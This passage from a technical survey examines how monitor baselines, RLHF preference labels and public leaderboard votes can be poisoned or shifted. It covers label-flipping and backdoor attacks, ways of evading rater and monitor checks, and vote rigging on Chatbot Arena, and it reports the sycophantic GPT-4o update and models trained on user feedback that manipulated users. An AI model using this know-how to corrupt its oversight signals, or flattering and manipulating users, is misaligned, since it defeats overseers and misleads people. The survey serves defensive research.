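When an agent's own log is the baseline, the bounded-share result does not limit how far the baseline can drift, because there are no honest data to pull it back. A bad update or a persistent user could also cause this drift, without the agent trying to mislead anyone.

A trusted set of inputs gives better protection, because the agent does not choose them. But activations from different models are not comparable, so after replacing a model the developer must run the new one on the trusted inputs and recompute μ and Σ. Every number in the baseline then comes from the new model. The monitor may still detect misbehaviour that occurs only on other inputs, but if the model also misbehaves on the trusted inputs, that behaviour becomes part of the baseline unless somebody checks the answers again.

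*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes systems whose guardrails learn from material generated during operation. One of them, DARWIN, evolves new attack prompts and trains successive versions of its guard on them. The survey describes the safety of the evidence used for these updates as "unresolved", even when detection improves. An error in choosing training examples can affect the guard, which helps decide what enters the next round.

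An independent check on outcomes can remove this circularity. Naagarajan and Streif accepted a run into the reference only if the database ended in the correct state, so a run would not qualify just because it ended with a polite but false report of success. This requires someone to define the correct outcome, which is much easier for a flight booking than for legal advice or research. A run can also reach the correct outcome through harmful steps.

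### Fixed references and stored versions

How much accuracy a fixed reference loses depends on how the system changes. When Naagarajan and Streif made their agent choose its words more randomly, AUROC against the old reference fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and a new reference restored it to 0.814. An operator might well accept a loss of that size to keep a baseline that live data cannot alter. But this was a mild change to one agent, so it is weak evidence about larger updates.

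A monitor with a fixed reference responds to accumulated change, so it takes longer to detect slow drift. When Fernandez extended the 300-step simulation to 1,000 steps, the alarm came at step 794 instead of step 256. In both runs, roughly four fifths of the drift had taken place before the alarm.

Comparing current behaviour with several past versions helps catch both sudden and gradual change. Sharif requires a rolling baseline, typically covering 24 hours, and a longer reference, typically covering 90 days, with an alarm when the two diverge. Whether this stops a patient attacker depends on whether the longer window also moves. If it does, and behaviour drifts steadily, the one-day average lags current behaviour by half a day and the 90-day average lags it by 45 days, so the gap between them settles at 44.5 days' worth of drift. An alarm set at one standard deviation would then miss a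 drift of 0.022 standard deviations a day, which adds up to about 8 standard deviations in a year.

Keeping old profiles that never change closes this loophole. An operator could compare current behaviour with profiles that are 1, 2, 4, 8, and up to 1,024 days old, covering almost three years with eleven comparisons. But if each comparison has a 1% false positive rate, up to 11% of checks could raise at least one false alarm. Old profiles may also contain personal data. Sharif notes that privacy law can require an operator to erase such records, and that erasing them may break the chain of signatures that proves nobody has altered the records.

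Abstractions Lab recommends keeping versions of the baseline so that an operator can restore an earlier one. Restoring it also discards everything legitimate that the monitor has learned since, and it works only if the operator knows roughly when the poisoning began.

Sharif also requires comparing an agent with others in the same role, since poisoning one agent's history does not change theirs. This comparison fails when all the agents run the same model and receive the same bad update, or when an attacker creates enough fake agents to dominate the group. To guard against fake agents, Sharif proposes that a recognised authority sign the list of members, but somebody must run that authority and keep the list up to date.

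### Approval and limits on total movement

A human reviewer can compare a proposed baseline with the first version, and can also check that the monitor still flags a stored set of known bad behaviour when it uses the new baseline. Abstractions Lab similarly recommends that operators regularly inject simulated anomalies and check that the detector catches them. Such a test covers only the behaviour somebody thought to include. In the image experiment, a detector whose reference was contaminated with one trigger still detected another almost perfectly, so testing with the wrong trigger would have given false reassurance.

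A monitor can also enforce limits automatically. Let b₀ be the first baseline, bₜ the baseline after update t, and d a measure of the distance between two baselines. The operator sets a limit s on each step and a limit S on the total:

- d(bₜ, bₜ₋₁) ≤ s
- d(bₜ, b₀) ≤ S

A step limit alone is especially weak when d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If actions are classified only by whether they use a safe tool, the fall from 72% to 26% in the simulation by Fernandez gives a divergence of 0.16. If the baseline makes the same change in ten equal steps, each step gives only about 0.002, because the divergence for a small change is roughly proportional to the square of that change. A step limit of 0.01 would allow all ten steps, while a total limit of 0.05 would stop the process a little over halfway.

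The total limit ends the drift, which the step limit never did, but it does not make the alarm fast. In the moving-average example, stopping the baseline after it had moved a total of 2 standard deviations would have delayed the alarm until week 50, when the behaviour reached 5.

Legitimate changes to the baseline also count towards the limit S. Once the baseline has moved by S, the operator must either tolerate repeated alarms or approve a new starting point, which lets an attacker move the baseline by up to S again. With annual resets, S would limit movement per year rather than total movement. The operator can avoid this by still comparing against the original b₀ after every reset, but then has to explain a growing difference between b₀ and current behaviour.

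S is also hard to choose, because it should be smaller than the distance to the nearest behaviour that the monitor must never accept. On the web server, the exploits lay just outside the ball, so an S that small would have left the baseline almost no room to follow legitimate traffic. Nobody has measured the equivalent distance for an AI agent.

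## Preference labels supplied by hired raters and by users

Preference labels directly record whether people approve of a system's answers, while a monitor built from the system's past behaviour checks for approval only indirectly. AI companies collect these labels by paying raters to compare answers and by asking users to approve or disapprove of them. Each rater or user controls only their own judgments, so an attacker has to shift the baseline by adding judgments or by corrupting some of the people who supply them.

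### From comparisons to scores

A rater reads a prompt x and two answers, y and z, and records which is better. Most training methods assume that these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each answer has a score r, and the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

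P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A gap of 0 means raters split evenly, a gap of 1 means 73% prefer y, and a gap of 2 means 88% do.

A reward model extends the scores to answers that nobody has compared. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, describe the usual design. The developer takes a trained language model, removes its last layer, and uses what remains to turn each prompt and answer into a list of n numbers, called features. The score is a weighted sum of the features. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimising

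L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred and y⁻ the one the rater rejected.

To train a language model π on these scores, the developer adjusts it so that its answers score highly without moving too far from the starting version π₀. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term penalizes the model for changing its choice of answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much that choice has changed, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the ideal solution, the model gives each answer with a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ).

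Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model by solving that formula for r:

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The developer can substitute what remains into L and train the language model directly on the labels, which still determine what counts as a good answer.

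### How fifteen flipped labels reverse a score

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 60 prefer A. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the loss is −60 log σ(d) − 40 log σ(−d). The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, so the fitted value of d is ln(60/40) = 0.41. If an attacker then flips 15 of the 60 labels for A, there are 45 labels for A and 55 for B, and the fitted value of d becomes ln(45/55) = −0.20.

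Training turns this small change in score into a large change in behaviour. The last column below is for a model that initially gives A and B equally often, with τ set to 0.1, as in the experiments by Kusaka and colleagues.

| Labels flipped | Recorded preference, A to B | Fitted gap d | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 98% |
| 10 | 50 to 50 | 0 | 50% |
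| 11 | 49 to 51 | −0.04 | 40% |
| 15 | 45 to 55 | −0.20 | 12% |

The optimiser has worked as designed in every row. Flipped labels change the reward model's scores and the model's answers together, so the answers still score highly. If somebody had tampered with the model's weights instead, its answers would have moved away from what the reward model scores highly, and a monitor using those scores could have raised an alarm.

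An attacker who cannot change honest labels can add false ones. If a share p of honest raters prefers A and the false raters always choose B, B becomes the majority choice once false labels exceed (p − ½)/p of the total. That threshold is 17% when honest raters split 60 to 40, and 44% when they split 90 to 10. Contested questions are therefore the easiest to attack, and a changed result is also least surprising on those questions.

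### Why labels from the same pool miss the shift

Developers usually hold back some labels to test the reward model. If the same raters supplied those labels, they contain the same proportion of flips. In the example, the corrupted reward model scores B higher and matches 55% of the held-back labels, while a model fitted to honest labels would match only 45%. The corrupted model therefore does better on the test, and a larger test set from the same raters would make that result more certain.

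An independent check can stop poisoned feedback from taking effect, as a small experiment in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) shows. An AI agent that writes rules for itself from feedback repeatedly wrote the rule the attacker wanted, but every version failed a test against clean reference answers. When the attacker had also poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the reference answers, the agent adopted the rule and kept it. These were single runs, and the feedback wasn't preference labels, so they don't establish how much poison a test of preference labels could tolerate.

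Even an independent test detects only what it covers. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons after flipping some of the labels, chosen either at random or because the model learned most about safety from them. They identified the latter with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into features that people can interpret. The scores below are for a reward model with 1 billion parameters on RewardBench, a separate public test.

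| Labels flipped | Safety score, random flips | Safety score, targeted flips | Chat score, random flips | Chat score, targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

About 500 targeted flips lowered the safety score by nine points, while 5,000 random flips did not lower it. A developer who tested only ordinary chat would have concluded that the worst-poisoned model was slightly better than the clean one. Results were much the same for a model with 3 billion parameters. However, the attacker in this experiment could choose which comparisons to flip from the whole dataset, whereas a hired rater can flip only those the company assigns.

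### How few labels an attacker needs

Researchers had demonstrated selective flipping by 2024. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) summarise two of the early studies in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* Wang and colleagues' RankPoison attack flipped labels so that a model wrote much longer answers but otherwise stayed close to its normal behaviour. Fu and colleagues used a set of tests called PoisonBench and found that small amounts of poisoned preference data affected a wide range of models. Models with a backdoor also often responded to variations of the trigger that were absent from training.

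Kusaka and colleagues asked how cheaply an attacker could get the same result. Let θᵢ be the share of raters who prefer the first answer in comparison i, and let Δφᵢ be the difference between the features of the two answers. If the features are fixed, the fitted reward model satisfies

Σ (σ(dᵢ) − θᵢ) Δφᵢ = 0

where dᵢ is the fitted gap. The labels affect the result only through the sum Σ θᵢ Δφᵢ, which is a list of n numbers however many comparisons there are. Two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model, and the attacker can pick whichever needs fewer flips. For example, if the feature difference in one comparison equals the sum of the differences in two others, flipping that one label does the work of flipping both of the others.

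The researchers applied this method to RankPoison attacks that flipped 5% of the labels, then trained three open language models with DPO. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the method needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, at best about 5,600 instead of 8,040. It needed 8% to 13% fewer on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons. It could not reduce the number of flips on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which is smaller than the number of features in two of the three models.

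Using fewer flips sometimes made the attack much weaker. On the largest dataset, the original attack made the answers of the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, 55% longer, while the version with 30% fewer flips made them only 27% longer. The theory guarantees an identical result only if the features are fixed and the attacker can adjust preference shares by fractions. Neither condition holds in practice, because DPO changes the whole network and a real rater can only flip a label or leave it alone.

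Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study how flipped labels affect DPO when the developer collects all the labels before training starts. They consider simple models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping label i then changes the gradient, the vector that guides each training step, by a fixed vector vᵢ that does not depend on the model's current weights. To reach a particular target, an attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to a known total, g.

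This gives a limit much like the one for the web-traffic detector, where each request could move the centre only so far. If no vector is longer than B, the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/B flips. The limit is tighter when the vectors point in different directions. If the cosine of the angle between any two is at most μ, then K flips can produce a total no longer than

B √(K + μK(K − 1))

With B = 1, ten flips in the same direction could add up to 10, but with μ = 0.2 they add up to at most 5.3, so no attack with ten flips can reach a target at a distance of 6. This kind of guarantee is useful because it holds however the attacker chooses the flips. But it covers only one target at a time, and an attacker who can't reach that target might settle for a nearer one.

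In tests on data from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the algorithms had to find 7 flips among 50 comparisons or 10 among 401. On the smaller problem, both algorithms found exactly the right seven, and the retrained model was about 19 times as far from its clean version as from the attacker's target. Yang and colleagues chose the flips first and computed each target from them, so they knew a solution existed. The tests confirm the mathematics, but they give little evidence of how often an attacker with their own goal would find a workable set of flips in the data for a large language model.

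### Poison at two stages of training

Developers normally train a model to imitate sample answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before training it on preference labels. Different people often supply the data for each stage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when attackers poison both stages. They planted a backdoor in Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 that made the models comply with harmful requests containing a trigger phrase, and measured how often the models complied.

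Poisoning 2% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data, about 90 examples, gave a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then reduced it to almost zero, which would suggest that preference training repairs the damage. The results for the smallest model after DPO show otherwise:

| Share of sample refusals poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
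| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The two attacks depended on each other even more when training used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons did almost nothing by itself, and the same was true of poisoning the sample answers. Doing both restored the backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest.

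Sanderson and colleagues describe splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between the stages as better than using it all on DPO. The percentages refer to different datasets, so the comparison is not between equal numbers of poisoned examples. The more important finding for a developer is that testing either stage alone can give false reassurance, because a little poison in the later data is enough to revive a habit the model already has.

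The researchers could measure the damage with a second reward model trained only on clean comparisons. This reward model gave clearly lower scores to the model's answers to triggered prompts. A developer could keep such a reward model as a fixed reference, but it would expose the backdoor only if the test prompts included the trigger.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also move the standard without anyone intending harm. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on Friday and the problem was clear by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions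 that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' votes sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, had said that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

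In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and an additional signal, users' votes, scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the votes have half the weight of the main signal, the frank answer still wins by 0.05. If the two have equal weight, it loses by 0.2. The change in weight is enough to reverse the result, even if every vote is honest and users' preferences stay the same.

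The update passed its tests partly because one of them used the same evidence as the new signal. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their votes, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The model had been trained to win approval, so it did well on this test. OpenAI's other automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. This gave OpenAI a fixed reference that would have counted against the update, but it had not turned that part of the document into a test.

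Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and theirs was the only check that picked up a problem. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when test results look good.

It is uncertain how much of the change came from the votes, because the same update altered the model's use of memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI said only that each change may have played a part. Other work makes the mechanism plausible. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), training on simulated user feedback produced harmful behaviour aimed at particular users, again without an attacker. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a social chatbot in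 public use, describes a version for which user engagement fell even though a reward model based on user traffic preferred it in more than 70% of comparisons. The developers concluded that they had trained the chatbot too closely to the reward model.

### Deliberate attacks through approval buttons

An attacker could use the same buttons to cause such a shift. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a user who can write prompts and vote on the answers but can't edit them and has no other access to the training data. The attacker gets the model to give a false or harmful answer and votes for it. The researchers then trained the model on these votes mixed with ordinary feedback, mostly using KTO, a method that learns from approvals and disapprovals of single answers instead of comparisons between pairs.

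With 200 of 2,000 votes poisoned, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, chose false statements about invented things in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. In open-ended programming tasks, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw 60% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the test would not have revealed the attack.

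Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about the invented things or the news, the model went back to its original answers, even in tests where 40% of the feedback was poisoned. False content appeared only when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were poisoned, and then in 16% of answers. The effect was also much weaker with DPO, at about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers, although Hillel and colleagues call it comparable. The code result is the most worrying, perhaps because the model could already write the insecure version and only had to be trained to favor it.

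The experiments also bear on whether an attacker needs a large share of the votes or just a large number. For the financial news, 100 poisoned votes mixed with 10,000 honest ones still produced a 73% success rate, and Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number matters most. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, cite a proof by Nika and others that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

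The two findings are probably compatible. The proof concerns an attacker who wants to control all of the model's behaviour, so every honest label counteracts the attack. The votes in the experiment concerned a narrow subject that the ordinary feedback hardly covered. If a dataset of 100,000 votes contains 100 false votes and 20 honest ones on the same subject, the attacker's share on that subject is 83%, but a provider that monitors only the overall share would measure 0.1%.

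Limiting votes per account helps only if one person can't easily open many accounts. Votes on public leaderboards, which are also preference labels, have the same weakness.

### Duplicate labels and questions with known answers

The simplest defence is to ask several raters about each comparison and take the majority. If 10% of raters collude, all honest raters agree, and the company assigns the work at random, colluders form the majority on 2.8% of comparisons with three raters and 0.9% with five. If colluders can choose their own tasks, they can gather on the comparisons that matter to them.

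The protection disappears on contested questions. When honest raters split 60 to 40 for A and 20% of all raters collude to choose B, a single label favours B 52% of the time and a majority of three favours it 53% of the time. Adding raters makes the wrong result more likely. Keeping all the labels instead of taking a majority doesn't help either. In simulations by Kusaka and colleagues, the share of labels the attacker had to flip barely depended on how many raters judged each comparison.

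Duplicate labels may be more useful for testing than for training. In *CharacterFlywheel*, three people judged each pair of chatbot answers, and the developers trained reward models on the unanimous pairs, on all the labels, or on one random label per pair. The three versions agreed with unanimous judgments about equally often (70.6% to 71.0% for one type of reward model, compared with 66.8% before training). When tested against single labels, the same models showed almost no improvement over the untrained one, because those labels were too noisy. The experiment had no malicious raters, but that much noise could also hide a modest attack.

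Gold questions, whose correct answers the company already knows, catch raters who click at random or reverse every label. They are less likely to catch someone who passes the work to a capable AI model, and survey panels have the same problem. They catch a colluder who answers honestly except on one subject only if some of them cover that subject and the colluder can't recognise them. Gold questions also need an answer that reasonable people accept, so they are hard to write for the contested subjects where a few false labels are enough to change the result.

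An attacker may not need dishonest raters. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked image generators by contributing the images that raters compare. One image in each pair looks good to people and fits the prompt, but the attacker has altered it slightly so that the software behind the reward model represents it as something else. The raters honestly prefer it, and the reward model learns to favour the hidden concept. Success rates reached 96.9%. Duan and colleagues argue that checks on raters cannot stop this, since every rater answers correctly. The attacker must be able to get images into the labelling process and must know which image-recognition software the reward model is built on.

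### Models of each rater's reliability

A company can also estimate how far to trust each rater from all the labels together. One way is to extend the Bradley–Terry formula with a reliability kⱼ for rater j:

P(rater j prefers y to z) = σ(kⱼ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)))

A careful rater has a high k, a rater who clicks at random has a k near 0, and one who reverses every label has a negative k. Fitting k and r together reduces the influence of random raters and can recover information from consistently reversed labels.

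The formula contains an ambiguity that colluders could exploit. Reversing the sign of every k and every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone can't show which group is reliable. Companies normally resolve this by assuming that most raters are honest. If false accounts form the majority, this assumption makes the honest raters look unreliable. A few gold questions would determine the sign, provided the colluders don't answer them correctly.

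A small group of colluders who falsify labels selectively is harder to detect. Suppose a rater labels 1,000 comparisons and normally agrees with the consensus on 80% of them. If the rater reverses 20 labels on one subject, the agreement rate falls to about 78.8%. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance, which would make the rate vary by about 1.3 percentage points. Thirty such raters could together supply 600 false labels.

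Colluding raters are easier to detect by looking for disagreements they share. Thirty people who each depart from the consensus on the same 20 comparisons stand out much more than any one of them would alone, as poisoned face images did when they all moved the template in one direction. But raters who share a religion, a dialect or a political outlook may also disagree with everyone else on the same questions. Removing every such group would protect a company's baseline from collusion but make it less representative. The company can't tell from the labels alone why the raters in a cluster agree, but it can investigate, for example by checking when their accounts were opened and who pays them.

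### Robust losses and rules that reward honesty

Some training methods allow for wrong labels in the loss itself. The usual assumption is that a share ε of labels is flipped at random, so the probability of recording a preference for A becomes (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d). This works well for careless raters, but it can make the effect of a deliberate attack worse. In the opening example, 45% of the labels favoured A after the attacker had flipped 15 in every 100. Setting ε to 0.15 and solving for σ(d) gives 43%, which is further from the honest 60% than the uncorrected figure. The correction is designed for errors in both directions, but the attacker flipped only labels for A. To recover the honest 60%, the developer would have to know that a quarter of the labels for A had been flipped and none of those for B, and then divide 45% by 0.75.

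Another approach is to remove suspicious comparisons before training. Shi and colleagues used their safety features to discard the 4% of pairs whose labels did least to support safe behaviour, and the smaller reward model's safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2. Deliberately flipped pairs should be among the first removed, because swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the sign of the feature score. But these tests removed ordinary noise from the original data, and the method scores pairs only on the quality the developer has chosen to protect. It would also discard honest labels from raters who think a model refuses too often.

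Economists have designed voting rules under which people gain nothing by misreporting their views. If raters score an answer from 0 to 10 and the company takes the mean, a rater who thinks it deserves a 3 can lower the result by reporting 0. The median removes that incentive, because a 0 and a 3 both count as one score below the middle. It doesn't prevent manipulation by fake raters, though. If they make up 20% of the raters and all report 0, the median falls from the 50th percentile of honest raters' scores to the 37.5th.

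When raters compare a single pair of answers and the majority wins, no rater has a reason to lie. A reward model creates one because it generalises from each label, changing the scores of other answers with similar features. A rater who cares about one subject may therefore gain by lying about another. Kusaka and colleagues found attacks that need fewer flipped labels, and these attacks depend on the same generalisation.

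Companies could instead pay a bonus when a rater agrees with a randomly chosen colleague. A rater then usually earns the most by being honest, if the others are honest too. But a group of raters can collude to collect the bonus, and an attacker who wants to change how a widely used model behaves may not care about the bonus.

A separate set of labels from raters the attacker cannot reach avoids many of these difficulties. In the opening example, 100 trusted labels would have a standard error of about five percentage points, enough in most cases to distinguish an honest 60% from a poisoned 45%. However, the figures in *CharacterFlywheel* suggest that such a set goes out of date quickly. A reward model trained on labels collected up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of the judgments in its own latest batch, but with only 56% to 58% of those from the following three months. Some of that decline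 came from changes in the chatbot's conversations rather than in what people wanted, and the developer would need new trusted labels to find out how much.

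## Votes on a public leaderboard of AI models

Chatbot Arena is a website that publicly ranks AI models using preference labels from anyone who visits. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or for a tie. The site hides the models' names until after the vote. It fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes together and ranks the models by score.

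The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then, in early 2026, Arena. Arena reports more than 5 million users and 60 million conversations a month. Many people treat its ranking as a measure of what the public prefers. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rankings influence people's choice of models, funding decisions and developers' earnings. Developers therefore have a reason to move this baseline.

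### Tracing an anonymous answer to its model

To rig a vote, an attacker has to know which answer came from the model they want to promote. In January 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested how well the site's anonymity prevents this, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The team came from Google, Berkeley and elsewhere, and included some of the site's operators. They collected answers from 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier to recognise one model's answers by the words they contained. With well-chosen prompts, it was right more than 95% of the time. Using only the length of an answer gave an accuracy of 63% to 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

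The researchers then simulated attacks on a record of about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker repeatedly submitted prompts, voted for the target model whenever the classifier recognised it, and otherwise did not vote. An interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, whether or not a vote follows. The last column below is calculated from the number of votes each model already had.

| Move | Votes | Interactions | Attacker's share of the model's votes |
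|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 3.4% |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | 0.7% |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6.2% |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 13.5% |

An attacker must submit far more prompts than votes because they can't choose which models answer. If the site picks evenly among 129 models, a given model appears in 2 of every 129 comparisons, or 1.6%. An attacker who needs about 3,100 chances to vote for that model must submit about 200,000 prompts. A newly released model appears more often, so the attacker needs fewer prompts.

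The attacker would probably cast more votes than the vote counts show. Huang and colleagues assumed that the classifier mistakes another model for the target 5% of the time. Because the target appears so rarely, these mistakes should outnumber correct recognitions by about three to one, and each would lead to an unintended vote for another model.

The 3,127 votes are only 0.2% of all recorded votes but 6% of the votes on the promoted model. The poisoned votes on financial news in the previous section had the same advantage.

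### How votes on other models change a ranking

A second study from January 2025, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* by Min, Pang and colleagues, used the comparisons that the first attacker skipped. A model's score depends on its opponents' scores, so a vote between two other models can change its rank.

Suppose a leaderboard has three models, A, B and C, and visitors have compared each pair 100 times. A and B have each beaten the other 50 times. A has beaten C 60 times, and B has beaten C 62 times. An attacker who wants A in first place then casts ten votes for C over B. The table shows the fitted scores, with C fixed at zero.

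| Model | Score before | Score after ten votes for C over B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A takes first place even though nobody has cast a new vote on it. Its score falls a little because it only drew with B, which now looks weaker, but B's score falls further. Four votes would have been enough. Three direct votes for A over B would also have been enough, but on a site with 129 models, that pair would come up only about once in 8,000 comparisons.

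Min and colleagues replayed about 1.7 million past votes and added 20,000 rigged ones. Target models rose by about 4 places on average when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included them, and by about 10 when the attacker voted strategically on every comparison. The strategic method still raised them by 5 or 6 places when they never appeared in the comparisons.

The paper's main claim is that hundreds of votes can raise a model's rank. That is plausible for a rise of a place or two, but most of the paper's detailed results use 20,000 votes. In the main test, the attacker also knew which models had answered. When the attacker didn't know this for half of the comparisons, the gain fell to between four and six places.

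Both studies were simulations and did not affect the live ranking. Huang and colleagues told the operators about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The operators said in the paper that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. They already had bot protection, rate limits and a check for malicious users, and they were adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. No confirmed case of vote rigging appears to have become public since.

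### What each defence adds to the cost

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × (price of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of the classifier)

where N is the number of actions, m is the number the site allows per account, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The classifier costs at most $440, which pays for collecting the models' answers to 200 prompts at $2.20 each. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so $440 is roughly the price of the whole attack.

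The next table applies the formula to the move from fifth place to first. The $2.20 comes from the study, but the prices of accounts and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that programs find hard) are illustrative assumptions.

| Defence | Assumed price | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA for every interaction | $0.002 each | $412 |
| Login, with 100 interactions per account | $1 per account | $2,060 |
| New prompt for every vote | $2.20 each | $6,879 |
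| New prompt for every interaction | $2.20 each | $453,200 |

At these prices, CAPTCHAs only double the cost. Requiring new prompts looks much stronger, because the attacker would have to collect answers and train a classifier for each one. This protection is weaker if the site rejects only prompts that have already led to a vote, because the attacker can then reuse a prompt until the target model appears, and needs about 3,100 prompts instead of 206,000.

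Even the lower figure may be too high. Min and colleagues trained a single classifier that also worked on prompts outside its training data. For each of three models, it recognised at least 22 of 30 answers from the real site. Their attacker also uses every comparison, which reduces N.

Once visitors have to log in, the site can compare each voter's record with normal voting. Huang and colleagues found that this catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target model is absent. It does not catch an attacker who follows the published ranking in those comparisons, because that ranking shows what normal voting looks like. The operators could publish slightly false scores and look for voters who follow them, but errors large enough to expose attackers would also make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

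Min and colleagues had similar trouble. Their attacker avoided most detection by casting about 20% of its votes normally, which reduced its gain in rank by less than 15%. Discarding votes against a clear favourite helped somewhat, but still let the attacker gain six or seven places instead of ten.

Arena has since added several filters, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In July 2025, it strengthened a filter for very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and another for conversations in which the visitor tries to identify a model. In September 2025, it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns.

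Arena describes the September filter as a defence against arbitrary voting, a problem worth fixing even without an attacker. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which a model moved by up to five places when 10% of votes were careless or hostile. It is unclear how well the filter would stop someone who imitates ordinary voters.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

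An attacker can also change the ranking using only honest votes. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can write all their prompts in Hungarian and vote for whichever answer is better. Fleisig and colleagues tested this by adding up to 10,000 votes in a single language to a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when the added votes used Hungarian prompts.

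Checks on voters can't detect this because every judgment is sincere, which is also why checks on raters missed the altered images in the previous section. The attacker has changed the mix of questions. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by subject or language and giving each group equal weight. Somebody then has to choose the groups, and an attacker can look for a specialty that doesn't have its own group.

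Adding models can change the ranking too. In the example with A, B and C, copies of a model that usually beats B but loses to A would lower B's score relative to A's. Fleisig and colleagues found that ten copies of a well-chosen model could raise another from 19th place to 4th. Combining copies with chosen prompts moved one model up 45 places. These results depend on the operator accepting ten nearly identical entries, which a simple limit on similar models would prevent.

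They also tried a scoring rule that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. Under this rule, the largest gain from copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

Larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate, because the number of votes an attacker needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, about three times as many as in the first study, so the move from fifth place to first might take around 9,000 votes today. The leaderboards for code and search have only about 100,000 votes each and should be much easier to manipulate.

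### Certifying how many false votes a ranking can withstand

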